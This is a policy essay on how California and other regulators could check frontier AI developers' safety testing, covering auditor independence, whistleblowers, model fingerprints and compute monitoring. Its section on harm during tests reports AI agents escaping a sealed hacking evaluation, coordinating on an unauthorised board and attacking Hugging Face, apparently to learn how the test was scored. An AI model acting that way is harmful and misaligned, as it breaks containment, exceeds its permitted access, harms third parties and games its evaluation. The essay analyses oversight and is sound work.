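Evaluators can depend on AI firms for tools as well as money. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. It had little choice if it wanted to get through the evidence quickly, but investigators would normally avoid relying on a tool so closely related to what they are investigating.

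Reformers have suggested several remedies:

- Companies and governments could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, which Siegel-Singh recommends and Anthropic has endorsed.
- The state could decide which auditor examines which company.
- The state could license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence.
- Companies could give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and leave each group full control over what it publishes. More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for this in an open letter.

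A common fund doesn't help much if Marlow still chooses the auditor, because the auditor still needs Marlow's goodwill to get the next job. Assigning auditors addresses this more directly by taking the choice away from Marlow. But an assigned auditor can do little if Marlow gives it slow or partial access, so the law would also need to grant a right of access. Using several groups helps in a different way, because the regulator can compare their reports and investigate discrepancies, such as one group reporting nine networks and another fourteen.

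### Evaluators inside the company

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to bring the two laws into effect sooner. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also told officials to report by 16 November, with outside experts' help, on whether large developers should have evaluators working permanently on their premises. The order did not require any company to admit them, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

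Embedded evaluators could catch all three of Marlow's tricks. They would notice if a planned test didn't take place, see results before anyone edited them, and learn of a new version when engineers made it. A week before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*).

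The danger is that embedded evaluators come to see the company's staff as colleagues. The Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure, but Boeing paid their salaries, whereas an embedded evaluator would be paid by a separate employer. Access is also less useful if the company controls what information can leave, as Anthropic did when METR investigated its research.

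*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, would partly solve this. It recommends that licensed organisations continuously assess the major developers' models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Marlow could still keep secrets from the public and its rivals, but not from the state. Independent testing would become compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, to basic standards set by the state. The report also asks the state to consider assigning the auditors itself.

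Officials could act on a finding by ordering an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The company could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would also have required companies to be able to shut their models down.

None of this is law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

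### Employees who report

An auditor sees only what it asks for, so it can miss problems that an employee may know about. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks or violations, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from punishing their own staff for doing so. The November report would extend the protection at AI companies to contractors and former employees. With that extension, the person who counted fourteen would be protected even if Marlow had hired a contractor to run the network test.

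A false figure is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a one in 100 chance of reporting that the figure is false, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If 200 know, which is the number who see Anthropic's full risk reports, the chance is 87%. For Marlow, about 180 people would have to know for the chance to pass the 83% needed with a $600 million fine.

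These figures are probably too optimistic for large groups, since each employee may wait for someone else to speak up, and all of them may own shares that would lose value. Marlow could also tell fewer people about the results. A law can counter that by requiring the company to circulate test results widely among its technical staff, which costs almost nothing.

A whistleblower's report gives the regulator a reason to inspect the logs or repeat the test on particular networks, which takes far fewer resources than repeating tests at every company. The report rarely proves a violation by itself.

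### The capacity of public testers

Someone in government has to read the audits and follow up the tips. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI concentrates on national security and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies choosing to submit their models, so neither body can find a false report at a company that declines to cooperate.

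The EU's AI Office is in a stronger legal position, but it has only about 125 people for all its duties. American bank examiners outnumber them by 480 to one, though this exaggerates the shortage because examiners supervise thousands of banks and there are far fewer frontier developers. If half the office's staff were split evenly among ten developers, each developer would get about six people. Six people could check Marlow's reports and follow up complaints, but they could hardly also repeat tests in biology, hacking and automated research.

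Computing is expensive but affordable. If a regulator spent $400,000, the amount METR's investigation used, on computing for each of ten developers every quarter, the total would be $16 million a year. Marlow's delay alone cost $500 million. The November report suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, California's planned public computing service.

Finding people is harder. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is far higher than at universities. The same small group also moves between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Thirteen people, including Ziosi, wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. One has since joined Anthropic, and another works for the state office that receives the law's incident reports. An adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and nothing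 suggests that they affected the report. A strict ban on hiring from industry would leave a regulator with very few candidates, so a waiting period like the twelve months in AB 1405 is probably the strictest practical rule.

### A model that changes after its test

A regulator can check whether Marlow is selling the model it tested by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a model's file of weights. Changing even one number in the file produces a different code. An inspector could record the code when the test begins and compare it with the code of the model running on Marlow's computers in June. This requires access to those computers, because a customer sees only the model's answers.

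But the codes would often differ for innocent reasons, because developers change their models frequently. A fingerprint can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change corrected its spelling or gave it a new hacking ability. The regulator would still need a rule about which changes require another test, such as the "substantial modification" rule in the American AI Security Act. It would also need a record of each change to check whether Marlow applied the rule honestly.

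The code also doesn't cover the software around the model. If Marlow removed the filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, the weights and their fingerprint would stay the same. Testers can catch this by opening an ordinary account and repeating some of the requests that the filter blocked in the test. They shouldn't tell Marlow which account is theirs, or the company could keep the filter on for that account alone. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen worked similarly.

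Reports of real incidents can also reveal a change that the tests missed. The November report would shorten California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from fifteen days to 48 hours. If a customer's modified version of Marlow's model attacked a hospital, the shorter deadline could give officials almost two more weeks to warn others.

All these methods depend on the model running on computers that Marlow controls. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can change them in private, and the regulator can't inspect every copy.

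### Developers that no regulator sees

Data centre owners may notice undeclared training, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. A rough calculation shows what they would be looking for.

Suppose that a specialised AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would then take about 8,000 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. To finish in a little over three months, a developer would need about 30,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, together they draw 42 megawatts.

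| Operations used in training | Chips needed to finish in about three months | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 42 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,000 | 4.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 300 | 0.42 megawatts |

A developer that rents 30,000 chips can't easily hide them from the cloud company that owns them, because the company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A law could require cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest customers and report any job above a certain size. If the developer built its own data centre, the chip maker and the electricity supplier would know about it.

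However, the cloud company may not know what the chips are doing. A business that answers millions of customers' questions with an existing model can also use thousands of chips for months, so a report of a large job only gives the regulator a reason to ask questions. A developer could also split the work among three providers. The regulator would then have to combine their reports, and false company names would make that harder.

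More efficient training weakens the method further. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with a hundredth of the computing power, it needs only 300 chips, and its training run is much harder to distinguish from ordinary jobs of that size.

Someone who downloads the openly released weights of a capable model can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it for hacking with much less computing power than its developer used. That person would not appear in any register or on any cloud company's list of large customers.

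How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the leaders. If an open model matches Marlow's model six months after 1 March, Marlow's delay and safeguards keep the ability away from most attackers until September. If the gap is only three months, the protection ends on 1 June, two weeks after Marlow's delayed launch. Hospitals could still use those three months to repair their networks, but only if the regulator tells them what the test found.

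Developers abroad are similarly hard to monitor. A regulator can stop a foreign company from selling its model domestically, but it can't send inspectors to a data centre in another country or make a foreign cloud company name its customers. Carpenter and Ezell note that some foreign developers may also have state backing.

Nearly thirty countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks that mid-sized countries and California could use their combined economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. That might work on companies that want customers in those places, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that publishes its model weights or works only for its own government. To check on those laboratories, countries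 would have to let each other inspect large data centres.

### Harm during the test itself

Even if regulators found every missing test and false report, models could still be dangerous while they are being built and tested. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

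Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A duty to report would not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened.

A check at release would also have come too late. The equivalent at Marlow would be a model that escaped from its forty practice networks in January and attacked a real hospital before anyone had added up the score. Newsom's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents.

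Mandatory testing could make such incidents more common. An evaluation of hacking capability gives a model the tools, time and encouragement to attack something. If the law requires more of these tests, and several outside groups repeat them, more people will be running dangerous experiments.

The tests therefore need safety rules of their own. At a minimum, someone outside the testing team should check that the practice networks are sealed off, the agents' actions should be monitored as they happen, and a person on duty should have the means and authority to stop them. The regulator could also require notice before a company starts a large test. The November report calls for independently verified containment plans and for large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

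Such rules can make a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and a model cut off from it may break into fewer networks. Testers can imitate the internet inside the sealed environment, but the imitation is expensive and never complete. For the most capable models, it is probably better to accept a somewhat low score, and set the limit lower to allow for it, than to risk an attack on a real hospital.

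In his September order, Newsom also asked whether companies should have to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model, and named the Hugging Face attack as an example (TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*). Reports of near misses during tests would be especially useful, because they could show other testers what to fix before anyone is harmed.

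### Missing tests are the easiest to catch

Regulators are most likely to catch a company that never runs a required test, at least when the model is on public sale. An official can see the gap in a register without understanding the model, accessing Marlow's computers or persuading an employee to talk. Marlow can't dispute the finding by arguing about elicitation or scoring, and deterring it from skipping a test takes a much smaller fine than deterring it from filing a false report. A legislature could set up the register before anyone has agreed on how to measure danger.
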